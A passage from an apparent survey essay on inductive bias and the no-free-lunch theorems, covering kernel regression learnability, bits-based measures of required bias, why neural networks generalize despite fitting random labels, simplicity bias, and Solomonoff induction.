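Without noise, the error is again an inner product of two lists, each with only one entry per pattern. The first list contains the error per unit of the target in each pattern, and the second contains the amount of the target, $v_i^2$, in that pattern. The separation between learner and world is less clean than in Wolpert's formula because the eigenfunctions and eigenvalues depend on the distribution of inputs as well as on the kernel.

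Suppose there are 100 patterns. A kernel gives 10 of them an eigenvalue of 1 and the other 90 an eigenvalue of 0.01. There are 10 training examples, no noise and no ridge penalty, and the target has unit size. The threshold $\kappa$ must satisfy

$$\frac{10}{1+\kappa} + \frac{0.9}{0.01+\kappa} = 10,$$

which gives $\kappa \approx 0.343$. The learnabilities are 0.745 for each favored pattern and 0.028 for each of the others, and $10 \times 0.745 + 90 \times 0.028$ is 10, up to rounding. The overfitting coefficient is 2.28. If the target lies entirely in the favored patterns, the error is $2.28 \times (1-0.745)^2$, or about 0.15. If it lies entirely in the others, the error is $2.28 \times (1-0.028)^2$, or about 2.16.

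For comparison, under an unbiased kernel, each input is similar only to itself. The learner reproduces the training answers and predicts 0 everywhere else. All the kernel's eigenvalues are equal, so each pattern has a learnability of 0.10, and the error is 0.90 for any target. The next table extends the comparison to other numbers of examples.

| Examples | Learnability, favored patterns | Learnability, other patterns | Error, target in favored patterns | Error, target in other patterns | Error, unbiased kernel |
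|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.432 | 0.008 | 0.52 | 1.57 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.745 | 0.028 | 0.15 | 2.16 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.931 | 0.119 | 0.009 | 1.54 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.988 | 0.446 | 0.0003 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

When the bias fits the target, 10 examples reduce the error more than 50 do with the unbiased kernel. When it doesn't fit, the error after 10 examples is 2.16, worse than the 1.00 from always answering 0. At the 10 training inputs, some combination of favored patterns comes close to the target's values even though the target contains none of them. Kernel regression matches the data mostly with these patterns, which give wrong values at the other inputs. By the formulas of Simon and colleagues, these patterns account for 1.20 of the error. Another 0.94 comes from the part of the target that the method misses on average, and the remaining 0.02 comes from random variation in the unfavored patterns.

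More data can therefore increase the error on a pattern at first. With no ridge penalty, the error rises from the first example if the pattern's eigenvalue is below $\sum_j\lambda_j^2 / (2\sum_j\lambda_j)$. Here that limit is 0.46, far above the unfavored patterns' eigenvalue of 0.01.

Real targets will usually mix favored and unfavored patterns. With 10 examples, this kernel beats the unbiased one if more than about 63 percent of the target, measured by $v_i^2$, lies in the favored patterns. Canatar and colleagues summarize fit, which they call *task-model alignment*, in a similar way. They rank the patterns by eigenvalue and calculate how much of the target lies in the top one, the top two, and so on. If one target has a higher share than another at every rank, its error relative to its size is lower for every number of examples.

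A stronger bias makes the error depend more on how well the target fits it. If the 90 small eigenvalues are 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the error with 10 examples falls to 0.015 for a target in the favored patterns but rises to about 17 for a target in the others. A ridge penalty makes the error depend less on the fit. In the original example, a penalty of 4.1 lowers the total learnability from 10 to 5.9. The error for a poorly fitting target falls from 2.16 to 1.31, but the error for a well-fitting one rises from 0.15 to 0.33.

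### Squared error and the averaging theorem

Averaged over the 100 patterns as targets, the biased kernel has an error of 1.95 and the unbiased kernel 0.90. This looks like a violation of the theorem that all learners tie on average. The average learnability is the same for both kernels, 0.10, so the difference must come from the way squared error scores guesses. For a target $f$ of unit size, the error is

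$$1 - 2 \times \text{learnability} + \text{mean square of } \hat f.$$

The first two terms average 0.80 for both kernels. The mean square of the learned function averages 0.10 for the unbiased kernel, which predicts 0 wherever it has no data, and 1.15 for the biased kernel, which makes large predictions there.

Unlike right-or-wrong loss, squared error favors guesses near the middle of the possible range, as it did in the earlier example with outputs from 0 to 18. Here the middle is 0.

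Wolpert made this distinction himself. *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) claims a tie only for scoring rules like right-or-wrong loss, and its companion paper is *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996). The abstract of a related working paper by Wolpert gives squared error as an example where some algorithms are better than others on average, but adds that even then every algorithm ties with a "randomized" version of itself. In the kernel example, flipping a coin for the sign of every prediction on an unseen input would leave the average error unchanged. Schurz, in *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, objects that the theorem's condition on the scoring rule is arguably too strong. That limits the claim that all methods tie. But squared error favors only cautious guesses here,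 and a cautious learner still needs a bias that fits to predict unseen outputs.

### Measuring bias in bits

The kernel formulas give the error for a particular bias. One can also ask how much bias a task requires. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, start from a broad collection of functions and define the required bias as

$$I = -\log_2 P(\text{low error on new data} \mid \text{fits the training data}).$$

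In the three-bit table, eight rules fit the data and only one of them gets all three open rows right, so the task requires 3 bits. If one wrong row is acceptable, four of the eight will do, and the task requires 1 bit. These figures assume that the eight rules are equally likely. Under the prior that leaves parity with a probability of 10/17, a world where parity is true requires only 0.77 bits for a perfect score. (The same logarithm measures the cost of a poor prior to a forecaster whose score depends on the probabilities given.)

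For real tasks, the 2023 paper starts with nearly all functions that do not vary on a scale finer than the distance between classes. It estimates that the data vary in 14 independent directions for the handwritten digits of MNIST, 27 for CIFAR-10 and 48 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The number of adjustable coefficients grows exponentially with the number of directions, but each training example fixes only one coefficient per class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so its 50,000 training images fix half a million coefficients, out of a total with more than thirty digits.

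The resulting figures are enormous upper limits, and they depend on several rough approximations. Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024) later estimated the probability more directly in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*. They sampled functions trained on the data, measured their errors on new data, fitted a curve to the distribution of those errors, and used the curve to estimate the probability of a low error. They did this separately for functions from kernel regression and for trained neural networks.

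| Task | Upper limit in bits, 2023 | Kernel functions, 2024 | Neural networks, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing an inverted pendulum | $4.4\times10^{9}$ | 29 | 1.0 |
| MNIST | $1.5\times10^{16}$ | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | $3.4\times10^{32}$ | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Omniglot, new characters from one example each | $1.8\times10^{145}$ | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

(The two versions of the pendulum task differ somewhat. For ImageNet, the 2023 paper gives about $10^{41}$ bits in its main text and $2.5\times10^{43}$ in an appendix.)

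All three methods rank the tasks in the same order, but their figures for CIFAR-10 range from hundreds of bits to more than $10^{32}$. The gap arises partly from comparing an upper limit with an estimate and partly from the choice of the initial collection of functions. The newer figures are also weak because they rely on the fitted curve being accurate far outside the range of observed errors, since no sample can include an event with a probability of $2^{-2568}$.

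The amount of bias a model contributes also depends on the starting point. By the 2023 measure, a simple linear classifier contributes $2.25\times10^{32}$ bits on CIFAR-10, nearly two thirds as much as the best network in the comparison. In the 2024 estimates, which start from trained neural networks, the linear classifier contributes 0 bits, because a typical network from the initial collection already does at least as well, and the best network contributes 7.2. A figure in bits therefore measures how far a chosen prior is from the functions that solve the task. The neural-network column is much lower for MNIST and CIFAR-10 because trained networks already fit those tasks better than the kernel functions do.

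*The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (Montañez, Hayase et al., 2019) instead measures bias as a difference in probability. It treats learning as a search through a finite set of candidates, some of which are correct, and defines bias as the method's probability of picking a correct candidate minus that of a uniformly random pick. By definition, a method with no bias toward the correct candidates does no better than random. A method's bias always sums to zero over all possible sets of correct candidates of a given size. For the three open rows there are eight candidates, so a random pick is right with probability 1/8. A learner that always returns parity has a bias of $+7/8$ if parity is the true rule and $-1/8$ if any of the other seven is. The sum is zero because the learner's probabilities add up to 1.

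This rule holds the distribution of the data fixed while the correct answer varies. Learning from real training data is possible because the data change with the correct answer. But the data are the same for all eight rules that fit the table, so any bias toward one of those rules is a bias against the others.

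## Why do neural networks generalize on real data?

Like kernel regression with no ridge penalty, neural networks can match their training data whether or not their bias fits the target. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained several image classifiers on CIFAR-10, then trained them again after replacing every label with a random one. A random label has no connection to its image, so no learner can predict such labels for new images better than chance, which is 10 percent with ten classes. The networks still learned the random training labels almost perfectly, with the same settings as before.

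| Network | Weights | True labels, training accuracy | True labels, accuracy on new images | Random labels, training accuracy | Random labels, accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three inner layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
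| Plain network, one inner layer | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Inception and AlexNet are *convolutional* networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. A larger Inception network also learned 95.20 percent of about a million random labels on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Training took longer than with true labels, but only by a small constant factor. The networks could also fit images made of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels, the error on new images rose steadily with the share randomized.

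These results rule out the usual explanation for a small generalization gap, which is a small model class. A network that can learn almost any labeling of 50,000 images in ten classes must be able to express nearly $10^{50{,}000}$ functions. Multiplying Hoeffding's limit by that number gives a value far above 1 for every possible gap, so it guarantees nothing. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that gradient descent can't be reaching only a small part of this class, because a small class can't match random labels, and the training error on them should then have been high.

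The same reasoning applies to any guarantee that depends only on the network, the images and the training procedure. These were the same in both runs, so the guarantee must be the same too. Inception's gap between training and test accuracy was about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones, so the guarantee has to allow for a gap of 90 points even when the labels are true.

*Regularization*, which gives up some fit to the training data for a simpler function, doesn't explain the difference either. The table shows results without it. Adding two common forms, a penalty on large weights and random cropping of the training images, raised Inception's accuracy on new images only from 85.75 percent to 89.05 percent.

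Sterkenburg and colleagues call this combination of a perfect fit to the training data and good predictions *benign interpolation*. The network can express vastly more functions that fit the true labels but generalize badly than functions that generalize well. Its inductive bias must therefore favor the functions that generalize well when the labels are true.

### A bias toward simple functions

Many researchers think neural networks generalize on real data because they are biased toward simple functions. One way to make "simple" precise is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, relative to a chosen programming language. If we pick a string of bits at random, the probability that a program at least $k$ bits shorter than the string prints it is at most $2^{1-k}$. So in nearly all the worlds in the uniform average, the labels of a large dataset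 have no short description.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real labels are different, and they use neural networks to show it. Imagine sending the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 to somebody who already has the images. A plain list takes $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32 bits per label, which comes to 166,000 bits. If both people can run the same classifier, the labels cost only about

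$$-\sum_i \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

bits, where $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label of image $i$. The sender also has to describe the classifier. Suppose it gives every correct label a probability of 1/2. The labels then cost 50,000 bits, and the whole message is shorter than the list if the description of the classifier takes less than 116,000 bits.

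Goldblum and colleagues compressed trained networks and used them to encode the labels of real datasets. Even counting the network and the decompression code, the encodings were far shorter than plain lists of the labels for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and most of the tabular datasets they tried. If the labels were uniformly random, the probability of saving even 100 bits would be below $10^{-29}$.

This is consistent with the random-label experiment. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels has in effect stored them, so describing the network almost certainly takes about 166,000 bits. A network with 1.6 million weights can store that much information.

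A short description also limits the generalization gap. If a rule's shortest self-delimiting program has $K$ bits, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its true risk exceeds its error on $N$ training examples by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

With 100,000 examples and 99 percent confidence, a rule's true error exceeds its training error by at most 5.9 percentage points if the rule can be described in 1,000 bits, and by at most 18.6 points if it takes 10,000 bits. The number of weights doesn't enter the formula, so even a huge network gets a useful guarantee if training produces a function that compresses well.

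Goldblum and colleagues applied this limit to networks used outside the domain they were designed for. They took tables from fields such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained a convolutional network on the images. Neighboring pixels in these images have no special relationship, so the network's built-in assumptions are wrong. The network still predicted well, and the limit came close to the measured error, so something more general than a bias toward photographs must have helped.

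They then looked at language models, which assign probabilities to the next piece of a text. They generated number sequences from small formulas built from addition, multiplication, whole-number division, the number 2 and the position $i$. For example, $(2+i)\times i$ gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that generates it. The probability that GPT-3 (2020) assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as complexity increased, and larger versions of the model assigned higher probabilities to the simple sequences than smaller versions did.

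GPT-3 might have learned this bias from its training text. To test whether the bias exists before training, Goldblum and colleagues had untrained GPT-2 models generate strings of ten binary symbols, with new random weights for each string. They measured complexity by the length of the block that a string repeats, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. The untrained models generated low-complexity strings exponentially more often than complex ones, and trained models showed an even stronger bias.

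Kolmogorov complexity, however, covers much more than repetition. The string 1001000010 has a 1 at each square-numbered position. This rule is short and works for any length, but by the measure of repetition the string is close to the most complex possible. The test with untrained models therefore shows a bias toward one kind of simple sequence.

### Measuring a network's prior

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied a seven-bit version of the three-bit problem, which has 128 inputs and $2^{128}$ possible rules, or about $3\times10^{38}$. An untrained network with random weights already computes one of these rules. To estimate the network's prior over rules, they drew random weights for a ten-layer network 100 million times and recorded the rule each time. They measured a rule's complexity by writing its 128 answers as a string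 and applying a compression method that looks for repeated pieces.

This prior is hard to change in most networks, so it is hard to tell whether good predictions come from the bias toward simplicity or from some other property. Mingard and colleagues used a type of network in which this bias weakens as the initial weights become more spread out. They trained one network with a spread of 1 and another with a spread of 8 on 64 of the inputs until neither made any errors, then tested both on the other 64. About $2\times10^{19}$ rules fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance.

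For simple target functions, the network with the stronger bias made far fewer errors. It usually learned a rule simpler than the target, while the other network usually learned a more complex one. Both did badly on very complex targets, as the no-free-lunch theorems would suggest for nearly all targets.

Yet even the network with the weaker bias strongly favors simple rules. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest ones are about $10^{25}$ times as probable under its prior as the average rule. This isn't enough because the number of rules with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each of them has a probability proportional to $2^{-\alpha K}$, together they have a probability proportional to

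$$2^K \times 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}.$$

When $\alpha = 1$, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is equally probable. When $\alpha = 0.9$, a complexity of 100 is 256 times as probable as a complexity of 20. The measured prior of the network with a spread of 1 was nearly flat across levels of complexity, while the other network's prior assigned much more probability to complex rules.

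Another test links this result to the random-label experiment. Mingard and colleagues restricted the learners to functions below some maximum complexity, then gradually raised the maximum. All the learners did best when the maximum equaled the target's complexity. Beyond that point, the random learner's error grew steadily, as the classical theory predicts for a growing model class, but the strongly biased network's error hardly changed. So a large model class does little harm to a learner whose prior gives the extra functions almost no weight.

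Mingard and colleagues could also calculate roughly how complex the learned rules would be. A rule that is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs agrees with $m$ random examples with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. Multiplying this probability by the prior gave a distribution close to the one that gradient descent produced, so in this problem most of the inductive bias was present in the network before training began. But $\varepsilon$ measures disagreement with the target function, so the calculation can't forecast what happens when the target is unknown.

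For MNIST and CIFAR-10, a larger spread of initial weights also made predictions worse, and the advantage of the stronger bias shrank when the experimenters corrupted a quarter or half of the MNIST labels. These problems are too large for the full calculation, so the argument that the same mechanism is at work depends on how closely these results resemble those from the seven-bit problem.

*Deep learning is not so mysterious or different* (Wilson, 2025) builds on the work of Goldblum and colleagues to give a general recipe for benign interpolation. As Sterkenburg and colleagues quote it, the recipe combines a flexible model class, a loss that requires fitting the data, and a bias toward the simpler functions among those that fit. In an example from Goldblum and colleagues, a high-degree polynomial has a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the square of its degree. With few data points,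 the penalized polynomial did at least as well as a low-degree one, and with many it did at least as well as an unpenalized high-degree one.

In the earlier arithmetic problem, a ranking by degree would have selected the straight line without removing the cubics from the model class. It would also have selected the line if the target had been the cubic $f_2$.

The recipe can also account for a pattern called *double descent*. As a model class grows, the error on new data often falls, then rises until the class is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, then falls again. A larger class contains every function in the smaller one, so its simplest function that fits the data is at least as simple as the smaller class's. This can reduce the error only if the simpler function also predicts new data better.

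### Tasks that the usual bias does not suit

A simpler function isn't always better. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which networks do better with a weaker bias toward simplicity. They varied the bias by changing the *activation function*, the fixed curve that each unit applies to its sum. The common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative sums into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. The ReLU strengthens the bias toward functions that change gradually.

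Teney and colleagues let a program design the curve instead. The program described the curve by its height at about 50 points, with straight lines between them. An inner loop trained a network with the current curve, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to reduce the error on examples left out of training. The program restarted the network with new random weights each time, so that the curve would work for networks in general. To measure the complexity of a trained network, the team moved in a straight line from one training input to another and added up how much the output rose and fell along the line.

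On four standard image classification datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, the designed curves were barely better than the ReLU. A search that began from the ReLU ended at a slightly smoothed version of it, similar to another widely used curve. The usual bias seems close to ideal for these tasks, perhaps because researchers developed these networks largely by trial and error on images.

They then gave the networks the same images but had them output the class as a single number. For MNIST, a picture of a seven should produce an output close to 7. Now the designed curves were clearly better, and networks that computed more complex functions were more accurate. Only the form of the output had changed. A single number has to move up and down between classes whose numbers have little to do with how the images look.

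On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, which predict through a series of tests on single columns. The designed curves closed this gap by letting the network's output change sharply at particular values. In a table, a small change, such as from one day of the week to the next, can have a large effect, whereas similar images usually have the same label. But the best level of complexity varied by dataset, and the ReLU did quite well on some.

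The usual bias did especially badly on arithmetic. Small networks often learn the training examples for a task like addition modulo 27 long before they can answer new ones, a delay known as *grokking*. A network with a curve designed for the task learned to answer new examples about ten times faster. Teney and colleagues also designed a single curve for 22 arithmetic and similar tasks, which averaged 61.5 percent accuracy, compared with 19.9 percent for the ReLU.

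Modular addition has an extremely short program, so a bias toward low Kolmogorov complexity should have made it easy to learn. But Teney and colleagues measure how much a function fluctuates between inputs, and by that measure modular addition is complex. Parity is also complex by that measure, even though it takes one line of code, because its answer changes whenever any single bit changes. Other researchers use different measures. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), for example, uses one based on frequency. Two papers that both report a bias toward simplicity may therefore be reporting different biases.

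This also helps reconcile Teney and colleagues with Goldblum and colleagues. The image networks that Goldblum and colleagues trained on tabular data did much better than chance, so the networks' bias fitted that data to some extent. Teney and colleagues show that a different bias would often have fitted better. Their networks were small and plain, though, and they leave open whether the more elaborate designs used in practice already correct some of the mismatch.

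A simple rule can also predict well for the wrong reason. Teney and colleagues made training images by placing an MNIST digit next to a CIFAR-10 photograph, so that either part alone revealed the label. ReLU networks used only the digit. When the digit no longer matched the label, their accuracy fell to 10 percent, the same as guessing. The digit rule was a *shortcut* that fit the training data perfectly. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that simple solutions to hard problems are suspect for this reason. Evolution needed millions of years to solve such problems, so a trivial solution probably depends on some accident of the dataset. The paper suggests training a deliberately weak network first and treating whatever it can learn as a possible shortcut.

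### Does simplicity explain the success?

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that current explanations do not account for why a bias toward simple functions helps in the cases where it does. Classical learning theory links simplicity to a small generalization gap, but only the simplicity of a model class, meaning its limited ability to fit arbitrary data. In the newer explanations, the network selects a simple function from an enormous class, and no known theorem links the simplicity of an individual function to a small generalization gap.

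The difference is easy to miss because people call both classes and individual functions "simple." A small class can consist of complicated functions, like the class of cubics in the arithmetic example. The functions $\sin(\alpha x)$ have very short formulas and only one adjustable number, but for any number of points, there is a set of that size on which the class can fit every yes/no labeling. How simple an individual function is also depends on the language used to describe it, as with parity.

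The limit based on program length gives shorter programs a better guarantee, but Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that it is useful only if some short program fits the data, which is an assumption about the problem. The limit holds even when the labels are random, but it gives no useful guarantee in that case because only long programs fit the data.

When the training error is zero, the generalization gap equals the true risk, so a guarantee of a small gap is also a guarantee of low risk. The worst-case no-free-lunch theorem rules out any such guarantee that holds for every data distribution. A theorem showing that simple functions generalize when they fit their data perfectly would therefore need an assumption about the world, for instance that the target function is itself simple in the relevant sense.

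Goldblum and colleagues offer evidence for such a premise by showing that the labels in many real datasets compress well. But their compressor is a trained network, which compresses labels well because it predicts them well, so this result nearly restates what needs explaining. They also used datasets that people had collected for machine learning, which may be easier than problems nobody has turned into a dataset. Their evidence therefore leaves open why real labels compress well, and Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss three possible replies.

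### The world is simple

One answer is to assume that nature favors simplicity. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2017), *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, in connection with this view. They also discuss the philosopher Eddy Chen, who proposes as a basic principle of inductive reasoning that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Chen accepts that nothing more basic can justify the principle, but thinks we need some such principle to explain why induction works at all. Mingard and colleagues take a related view, suggesting that the success of neural networks across the sciences must reflect something deep about the natural world.

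Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this gets the direction of explanation wrong. The success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple, but they want the simplicity to explain the success. That is not a serious problem by itself, because a fact can be evidence for its explanation, as wet streets are evidence for rain. But "the world is simple" explains too little. Modular addition follows a simple rule, yet ordinary networks are slow to learn it. Simple laws of physics also don't imply a simple rule for getting from pixels to the word "frog". To explain why networks do well on photographs and less well on some tables, the claim would have to specify a kind of simplicity that the photographs have and those tables lack.

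### People make the data simple

The simplicity might instead come from the way people produce data. For example, people chose CIFAR-10's ten classes and its image size of 32 by 32 pixels. Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest that collecting and sorting data can leave simple patterns in it, even if nobody puts any particular pattern there by hand. A network that can try out an enormous number of patterns may then find them.

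Human preparation of the data must be part of the explanation, because no network could learn to classify images into categories that people had assigned at random, but it seems weaker as a general account. Sterkenburg and colleagues themselves note that text from the internet involves hardly any such preparation. Tables are among the most heavily prepared data, since somebody has chosen and defined every column, yet the usual bias of neural networks often fits them worse than that of decision trees. Human preparation may well make data simple, but not necessarily in the sense that suits a neural network.

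### Different domains have different structure

The remaining option is to give up on a universal principle and look for structure in one domain at a time. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (Batterman and Woodward, 2025) does this for images. In Sterkenburg and colleagues' summary of the argument, the puzzle about generalization arises because statistical learning theory assumes so little about the data. Real images follow very particular probability distributions, and deep networks succeed because they are good at finding and using that structure.

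Part of this structure is *power-law scaling*. A quantity follows a power law if it is proportional to $r^{-a}$ for some fixed $a$, where $r$ might be the distance between two points in an image. Doubling the distance always divides the quantity by $2^a$, whether the distance grows from 2 pixels to 4 or from 20 to 40, so no single scale stands out. Images of pure noise have no such pattern because even neighboring pixels are unrelated.

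The other part consists of *higher-order correlations*. An ordinary correlation relates two pixels, for example whether one tends to be bright when the other is. An $N$-point correlation function extends this to the average product of the values at $N$ pixels. Groups of three or more pixels can contain information that no pair does. Suppose three pixels each take the value $-1$ or $+1$, with the first two chosen by coin flips and the third equal to their product. Every pair is uncorrelated, since the product of any two averages zero. But the product of all three is always $+1$, so any two determine the third. The outline of an object in a photograph likewise involves many pixels at once.

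According to Batterman and Woodward, datasets have these regularities because of facts about the world, not because of how the data were collected. Their explanation can be checked in part, since correlations and power laws can be measured without training a network. Some researchers now try to use such measurements to calculate what a network will learn.

The structure of the images can explain generalization only if the labels also depend on the structure that networks pick up. When Zhang and colleagues randomized the labels of CIFAR-10, the images kept all their correlations and power laws, but accuracy on new images fell to chance. It is plausible that the labels of photographs depend on this structure, because the objects that people name also produce many of the correlations between pixels, but this is a further assumption.

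Images contribute something even without meaningful labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports experiments in which networks were trained on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then on different images with real labels. Training on random labels first sometimes helped the later training, which suggests that the networks had learned properties of the images. In other conditions it hurt, because the later layers had become too specialized.

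Of the three replies, the local one agrees best with the experiments of Teney and colleagues, in which even two tables of data could require different biases. On that view, success with photographs doesn't guarantee success with a new kind of data until someone has checked whether it has the same structure. Batterman and Woodward leave open whether the power laws they describe for images also occur in other domains. Goldblum and colleagues give some reason to expect that domains share structure, since networks designed for photographs also made useful predictions about flight delays.

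## Can one general-purpose prior serve every real problem?

If photographs, tables and arithmetic need different assumptions, someone has to find a suitable prior for each new kind of data. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a single prior for every kind of data. This *universal prior* gives some weight to every pattern that a computer program could predict, and more weight to patterns with shorter programs. Predicting with this prior is called *Solomonoff induction*.

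### A mixture of predictors

Solomonoff's learner sees a sequence of bits one at a time and assigns probabilities to 0 and 1 before each bit. This setting covers many problems, because computers store text, images and labels as bits. If a predictor gave probability $p$ to the bit that occurred, its *log loss* for that bit is $\log_2(1/p)$. The loss is one bit when $p = 1/2$, almost zero for a confident correct prediction, and large for a confident mistake. Let $\nu(x)$ be the product of the probabilities that predictor $\nu$ gave to the bits of a sequence $x$. The predictor's total loss on $x$ is then $L(\nu,x) = \log_2 \frac{1}{\nu(x)}$, the same quantity used earlier to measure the number of bits needed to send the CIFAR-10 labels.

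Now take a list of predictors $\nu_1, \nu_2, \dots$ and give each a positive weight $w_i$, so that the weights add up to at most 1. The mixture of these predictors is

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x).$$

The mixture predicts each bit with a weighted average of its members' predictions. After each bit, it multiplies each member's weight by the probability that member assigned to the bit, then rescales the weights. The same calculation raised parity's probability from 10 to 59 percent in the three-bit problem.

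Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a two-line proof that the mixture never does much worse than any member with a substantial weight. No term in the sum is negative, so $\xi(x) \ge w_i\,\nu_i(x)$. Therefore

$$L(\xi,x) - L(\nu_i,x) = \log_2\frac{\nu_i(x)}{\xi(x)} \le \log_2\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

This limit holds for every sequence, even one that an adversary has picked, and it doesn't grow as the sequence gets longer.

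A small example is a programming language with only three programs, 0, 10 and 11. Each program is a predictor, and a program of $\ell$ bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell}$. The sequence to predict is 010101 and so on.

| Predictor | Program | Weight | Loss after 10 bits | Loss after 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 always equally likely | 0 | 1/2 | 10.00 | 100.0 |
| 1 always has probability 0.9 | 10 | 1/4 | 17.37 | 173.7 |
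| 0 and 1 alternate, with probability 0.9 | 11 | 1/4 | 1.52 | 15.2 |
| Mixture of all three | | | 3.51 | 17.2 |

The mixture loses just under 2 bits more than the alternating predictor, for which $\log_2(1/w)$ is 2. After ten bits, the alternating predictor already has 99.4 percent of the weight.

On the sequence 00110011 and so on, no member does better than the one that treats the bits as coin flips. The mixture therefore eventually loses about one bit per prediction for as long as the sequence continues. Like the guarantee for cross-validation, the limit on the mixture's loss is relative to how well the members do, so it doesn't promise a low loss.

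### Every program as a member

Solomonoff's mixture includes every program for a *universal* computer, one that can imitate any other computer if its program begins with suitable instructions. A program of $\ell$ bits again gets the weight $2^{-\ell}$. These weights add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another. Equivalently, one can feed the computer coin flips in place of a program and ask how likely its output is to begin with $x$:

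$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $U(p)$ is the output of computer $U$ on program $p$, and the sum counts only programs that end as soon as $x$ has appeared. (Some programs stop printing at some point, so the probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than 1.)

By the limit above, the universal prior loses at most about 1,000 bits more than a predictor with a 1,000-bit program. Over a million predictions, that averages at most about a thousandth of a bit per prediction. Over the first 500 predictions, the guarantee is useless, because assigning probability 1/2 every time loses only 500 bits.

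Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, show that the averaging theorem fails if the universal prior replaces the uniform average. In their setting, the inputs are all strings of $n$ bits, and the learner is given the yes/no answers for all but $k$ of them. If every given answer is yes, their learner guesses yes for the rest. The probability of the rule "always yes" stays above some fixed positive number as $n$ grows, while each rule with exceptions among the $k$ unseen inputs becomes ever less probable. In all other cases, the learner gives every unseen input the same answer, choosing the one with the lower average error under the prior, which is at most 1/2. So for large enough $n$, the learner's average error over all cases is below 1/2.

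Lattimore and Hutter themselves call this result "extremely weak". They doubt that the best algorithm would do well without good training data, even if problems came from the universal prior. They also point out that all learners still tie under some uneven priors.

The result replaces the uniform average with a different one. In Wolpert's formula, this changes the world's list to one that suits the learner. Lattimore and Hutter defend the change by arguing that problems without structure are no more interesting than predicting coin flips. That is a good reason to reject the uniform average, but it doesn't show that real problems have the kind of structure that short programs can describe.

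### No computer can run it

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against a universal method of inductive inference, aimed at Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. In Sterkenburg's version, we build a sequence against any given computable predictor. At each step we compute its prediction and choose a bit to which it gave a probability of at most 1/2, so its loss grows by at least one bit. Because we built the sequence by computation, some other program predicts it perfectly. After a million steps, the first predictor's total loss is at least a million bits greater than that program's, and the gap keeps growing.

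Therefore, no computable predictor can have a fixed limit on its extra loss relative to every other computable predictor. The universal prior has such limits, so no computer can calculate it. To find $M(x)$, we would have to know which programs will eventually print $x$. Some run forever without printing $x$, and no general method can identify them all.

One can approximate $M(x)$ by running more programs for longer, and the estimates only rise toward the true value. But the probability of the next bit is a ratio of two such numbers, and a ratio of rising estimates can rise or fall. The estimated predictions eventually converge, but one cannot tell how close they are at any moment. Anyone who wants a prediction has to stop the approximation at some point. Sterkenburg points out that if a computable rule decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction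 defeats it.

Different approximations of Solomonoff prediction also needn't agree in the long run. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that supporters therefore can't combine two common defenses. They answer the worry about computability by pointing to approximations, and the worry about the choice of programming language by pointing to long-run agreement.

Nobody has reason to expect the sequence that Putnam's argument constructs to defeat their predictor, so an approximation could still be very useful. Computing time is a more practical problem. Ebtekar and colleagues describe an approximation that runs all programs in parallel and gives a fraction $2^{-\ell}$ of the computing time to each $\ell$-bit program prefix. It competes with every predictor that is both fast and short, but the slowdown grows exponentially with the predictor's length. For a program of only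 50 bits, the factor is about $10^{15}$.

### Short in which language?

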